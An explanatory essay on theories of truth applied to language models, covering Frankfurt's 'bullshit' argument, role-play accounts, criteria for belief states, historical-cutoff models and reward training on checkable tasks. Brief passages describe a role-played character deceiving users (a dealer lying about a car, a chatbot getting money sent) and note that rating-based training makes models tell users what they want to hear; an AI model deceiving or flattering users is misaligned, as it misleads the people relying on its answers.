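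Pragmatists connect truth with inquiry and action. For Charles Sanders Peirce, true beliefs are the ones that would remain settled at the end of a long inquiry. A model's training text records an inquiry that hasn't finished, so the best-supported answer in it may still be false. For William James, true beliefs are satisfactory to hold and won't conflict with later experience, so the claim about cakes fails when somebody burns one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* describes other versions, in which the standard is whether a speaker is warranted in making a statement. A lucky guess at a birthday would fail that standard.

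Deflationists think there is much less to explain. On their view, to say that "snow is white" is true is just to say that snow is white. Checking whether a model's answer about snow is true means looking at snow, and a model doesn't need a concept of truth to answer correctly. The word "true" is still useful for generalising, since "Everything in the almanac is true" lets us assert all the almanac's statements without listing them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned something similar, with one random tag coming to mean roughly "the following statement is true" and the other "the following statement is false".

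### A text, an assertion and an internal state

Theories of truth also need something for truth to apply to. Philosophers have proposed beliefs, sentences, utterances and propositions (what a sentence expresses). Whatever they choose has to be meaningful, or it couldn't be right or wrong about anything. A language model has at least three candidates.

One thing "true" could describe is the text that a base model predicts. Given the opening of The Onion's story about geologists, a base model might continue with advice to eat a small rock every day. That sentence is false, but it is a good prediction of how the story continues, and nobody is actually recommending that people eat rocks.

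The same sentence becomes an assertion when an assistant gives it in reply to a question about diet, because the user asked what is true and takes the reply as an answer. People can argue about whether the software or the company that offers it is making the assertion, but a user who follows the advice is worse off either way.

The third candidate is an internal state, such as the activations a probe reads. It can be true or false only if it represents a claim, so researchers have to show that it does before calling it a mistaken belief.

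The three can differ within a single conversation. If a user asks for a speech by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, most sentences in a good reply will be false, but the assistant won't have misinformed the user. Its internal state may still distinguish the true sentences from the false ones.

### Are language models indifferent to truth?

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. A student who hasn't done the reading and wants to sound knowledgeable may not care about it at all. Some philosophers think this describes chatbots better than the usual word "hallucination", which suggests that a chatbot perceives the world and sometimes perceives it wrongly. Their argument considers two possibilities:

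1. If a chatbot has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey the truth.
2. If it has intentions, they match what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce text that passes for human writing, whether accurate or not.

In both cases the chatbot is indifferent to truth, even when its answer is correct. Good bullshit usually contains some truth, which helps make it convincing. A bolder version of the argument adds that chatbots mislead people about what they are doing, because they seem to be speakers with beliefs. The argument's defenders are less sure of this version because it requires a chatbot to have something like an intention to mislead.

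The first possibility may well be true, but knowing this doesn't help a user much. A thermometer has no intentions either, and people rely on it because its reading depends on the temperature. A chatbot's user needs to know whether it would have given a different answer if the facts had been different. Defenders of the argument anticipate a similar objection about rocks, which also care about nothing, and reply that chatbots, unlike rocks, produce sentences that look like claims. This explains how a chatbot can mislead people, but not how often it does.

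The second step draws a conclusion about how a system works from what it was built to do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject that kind of inference. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, not people with true beliefs, yet humans track the truth about many things because this helps them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text. Experiments are needed to find out whether any model does so.

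Defenders of the argument also doubted that connecting a chatbot to a search engine or database would help much, because they thought the material would only make its answers sound more convincing. Later evidence is mixed. Several chatbots corrected false answers after Full Fact put its fact checks online, but AI Overviews also repeated a retrieved tip to put glue on pizza.

The argument is strongest for pretraining. The cross-entropy loss has no term for truth, so "indifferent" describes it accurately. The word describes a finished assistant less well, because developers now also train assistants on tasks that reward only correct answers.

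### Characters who tell the truth

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, agree that a base model has no beliefs or intentions of its own, but they think it can play characters who do. A developer starts the conversation with a hidden description of a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues as such an assistant would. On this view, telling the truth is part of the role, so a model asked for the capital of France stays in character by answering "Paris".

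"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improvising actor, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A human player picks an object at the start, while a chatbot only has to give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, the model never settles on a single character but narrows the range of characters as the conversation goes on.

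The idea of role play allows Shanahan and colleagues to distinguish three kinds of falsehood by behaviour alone.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | What happens when people ask again |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes something up | A birthday it never learned | The answers vary widely |
| The character is sincere but misinformed | "France are the world champions", from a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup | The same wrong answer returns |
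| The character is deceiving the user | A car dealer who lies about a car's age to one buyer and its mileage to another | The answer depends on what the user already knows |

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, which fits the first row. Someone who plays both buyers will discover the dealer's lies, because the dealer has to tell each buyer the truth about whatever that buyer already knows.

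At a temperature close to zero, even a made-up answer repeats itself, so these tests can detect variation only if the software samples at a higher temperature. A model that has learned the right answer might also repeat a falsehood because it is playing a character with mistaken views, such as a Victorian doctor.

Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and call the effect of later training unclear. They suggest that it may make the model harder to distinguish from its characters. Post-training changes the model's parameters so that it plays much the same assistant in almost every conversation, which makes it less obvious what the word "role" adds. The word also makes no practical difference to a user who acts on a false answer. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point when they say that a user whom a chatbot has deceived into sending money to a real bank account would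 take little comfort in learning that it was only playing a part.

### When would an internal state count as a belief?

We could try to find out what a model believes by asking it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in counting a model as believing something if it consistently asserts it, or says things that agree with it, when asked directly. This is easy to test, but a model that consistently gave answers it didn't believe would also pass.

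Researchers can give people a reason to be honest by paying them for accurate forecasts. Under a rule called the Brier score, someone who announces a probability of x that it will rain might receive

1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains, and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't.

Under a payment rule that rewards honest forecasts, a person who thinks the chance of rain is 70% can expect 79 cents for announcing 0.7, 75 cents for announcing 0.5 and 70 cents for announcing 1. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that such payments don't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may have no use for it. The cross-entropy loss also rewards honest probabilities, but these are probabilities of what a writer will put next, not of whether it will rain.

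They therefore propose to look inside the model for a state that plays the part of a belief, and set four conditions for it.

- Accuracy means that the state usually marks true statements as true, on questions where the model has had every chance to learn the answer. It needn't be right about string theory.
- Coherence means that it respects logic and survives rewording. It should treat "Paris is in France and Proust was French" the same way when the two halves change places, and should reject "Paris is not in France".
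- Uniformity means that one way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants.
- Use means that the model relies on the state to decide what to write. Suppose researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. A model that used this state might then recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough alone. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by most Westerners". They can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent state's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. However, what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, as is a description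 of an imaginary world.

For simple facts, the probing experiments described earlier are decent evidence of accuracy, coherence and use. The evidence for uniformity is weaker, because probes often failed on new kinds of task or reversed during a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein saw some evidence against uniformity in 2024, though they expect better methods to make the requirement easier to satisfy. They also leave open how stable a belief has to be during a conversation.

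Accuracy is an odd requirement for a model that has read mostly falsehoods, because the model might draw sensible conclusions from bad evidence, as a person raised among liars would. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. They chose truth because it is much easier to test and better explains why models perform well, but they acknowledge that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially chosen text.

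### What people believe and what is so

Anyone who learns from other people's statements has to distinguish what is true from what somebody believes is true. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that cracking my knuckles causes arthritis. Do I believe that cracking my knuckles causes arthritis?" The answer is yes, regardless of the medical evidence.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested models on questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. The later version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Machine Intelligence, November 2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. All of the models had trouble acknowledging that a user held a false belief. When the user's belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

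In the earlier tests, the models scored 80.7% on questions about what a third person believed and 54.4% on questions about what the user believed, according to the summary of results for *Belief in the Machine*. They can evidently attribute a belief to somebody, so the low scores don't show that they can't distinguish what someone believes from what is true. A likely explanation is that post-training taught the models to correct users' mistakes, so they answer whether a belief is true when asked whether the user holds it. These figures can't confirm that explanation.

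The models also didn't reliably recognize that knowledge requires truth, a weakness that bears more directly on learning from text. "The doctor knows that the drug works" implies that the drug works, while "The doctor believes that the drug works" doesn't. A model that ignored the difference would learn too much from reports of opinion, or too little from reports of knowledge. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are well behind current models, which may do better.

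### Sherlock Holmes and Pluto

"Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" would be marked correct in a quiz, although Holmes never existed. In a 1978 article on truth in fiction, David Lewis explained that people leave out a phrase such as "in the Holmes stories", and the sentence is true only when read with that phrase.

Lewis also asked what makes something true in a story, since authors leave so much unsaid. Roughly, his answer is to imagine worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact, pick those otherwise most like the real world, and see what is true there. Baker Street is closer to Paddington station than to Waterloo, so it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lives closer to Paddington, even if no story mentions it. In another version, Lewis replaced the real world with the world as people of the author's time believed it to be.

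Novels and fan sites rarely include a phrase like "in the story", so a model has to learn when it applies. Google's AI Overviews, for example, described fictional monsters from the SCP Foundation as real. Researchers' labels can also obscure the distinction between truth in a story and truth in the world. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as a true statement, which is reasonable for a study of fiction, but a probe trained on such examples learns to give high scores to statements about fictional characters.

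Texts can also disagree because a word's meaning has changed. Before 2006, nearly everything written about Pluto called it a planet. That year the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes it, and most later text calls it a dwarf planet. Pluto itself didn't change. On Lewis's account of language as a convention, a writer who called Pluto a planet in 1990 and one who said it wasn't in 2010 can both be right, because they use the word differently.

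Early estimates put Pluto's mass close to the Earth's, but the current figure is about 0.2% of that. Those estimates were wrong, whereas Pluto stopped being classed as a planet because the definition changed. A model trained only on older claims and the newer ones that replaced them couldn't tell the correction from the change of definition. It could learn the difference from the many articles that explain what happened. Some astronomers still reject the new definition, so the most accurate answer to "Is Pluto a planet?" includes the definition being used.

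### Models that have read only old books

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on text from before a particular year, so researchers can study a model whose best sources were wrong. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text written before 1913. They restricted its post-training vocabulary to words from historical documents, and wrote a test about 2,344 events to check what the model had learned and whether later knowledge had leaked in. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models of the same kind, lists a series called Ranke-4B with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

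The largest of these models is probably talkie. According to *Introducing talkie*, it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge from its answers, especially when a later event is only a cause or effect of what the user asks about.

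If talkie has learned its sources well, it should reject continental drift, as most geologists did in 1930. Its answer would agree with the experts and with most of its training text, and would be reasonable given the evidence it had. It would still be false on the correspondence theory, because the continents were moving in 1930 too. The experts' agreement wouldn't make it true on Peirce's view either, because inquiry into the question hadn't ended.

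A model of this kind could also help show what truth probes detect. Researchers could train a probe on statements that experts accepted both in 1930 and today, then test it on statements about which experts have since changed their minds. If the probe rated the old consensus as true, it would be detecting what the text supported. It probably couldn't do anything else when the text contains no sign of the mistake.

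Sometimes the text does contain a sign that something is wrong. By 1913 astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc a century. Albert Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with general relativity. A model trained on text from before 1913 could in principle detect that the theory and the measurements didn't fit together. But it couldn't work out from coherence which one to change, because an unseen planet near the Sun would also have explained the difference. Some astronomers had spent years looking for one.

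### Checks that don't depend on what people say

Astronomers found the problem with Mercury's orbit by measuring it. Base models learn about measurements only from what people write, but part of post-training can use results that don't depend on anyone's opinion. For a programming task, it works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program runs each solution on test inputs and gives it a reward of 1 if the outputs are right and 0 if they aren't.
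3. Training makes the successful solutions more probable and the others less so.

In one common method, the size of each change depends on how far the reward is above or below the average. If two of eight solutions pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the two that passed count for +0.75 each and the other six for −0.25 each.

The same method works for mathematics problems with known answers. It trains towards a different goal from pretraining. If the model gives possible answers the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and their rewards are r₁, r₂ and so on, training tries to increase the expected reward,

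p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

In the earlier example of 100 writers, 60 gave one wrong answer, 25 gave the true answer and 15 gave another wrong answer. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.25, but the expected reward is highest when that probability is 1, because only the true answer is rewarded. A reliable check can therefore teach a model to prefer a minority answer, whereas a vote among the writers would select the wrong answer that 60 of them gave.

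This works only if the model occasionally finds the right answer. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of including a right answer, and training has nothing to reinforce in a batch without one.

Proofs can be checked more strictly, using Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerned how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional shape to another. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and other mathematicians reported the result, and the proof passed Lean's check. Choosing the most common answer in mathematicians' earlier writings could not have produced the disproof, because none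 of those writings contained the answer.

Most proofs still need careful readers. About 45% of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October came with code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. These results show that a model trained largely on human text can reach truths that its text doesn't contain, but they don't show how much of this ability came from training on checkable tasks, from pretraining or from making many attempts.

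Each kind of check also leaves something open.

| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a program | It gives the right outputs for the tested inputs | Other inputs, or tests that don't match what the user wanted |
| A proof checker | The formal statement follows from the assumptions | The formal statement may not express the original problem |
| A measurement | The prediction matched the reading | A faulty instrument, or a wrong theory that makes the same prediction |
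| An answer key | The answer matches the key | Whoever wrote the key may have made a mistake |

A developer who rewards a model for matching an answer key still relies on the testimony of the person who wrote it. The people who checked TruthfulQA's answers disagreed with some of them.

For many questions, nobody can run a check. A program can't establish whether a remark from 2009 was ironic, why a dead politician resigned, or whether a promise should outweigh a friend's needs. Developers often rely instead on human ratings, which reward whatever the raters find convincing. Herrmann and Levinstein say that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear.

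These questions may lack a check for different reasons. Some philosophers are pluralists about truth. Michael Lynch, for example, suggests that truth may be a kind of correspondence for claims about physical objects, but something closer to warranted assertion for moral claims. If so, no outside measurement exists for a moral question, so training isn't missing one. The politician, however, did resign for some reason, even though training can only reward a model for agreeing with the surviving letters or with historians' interpretations of them.
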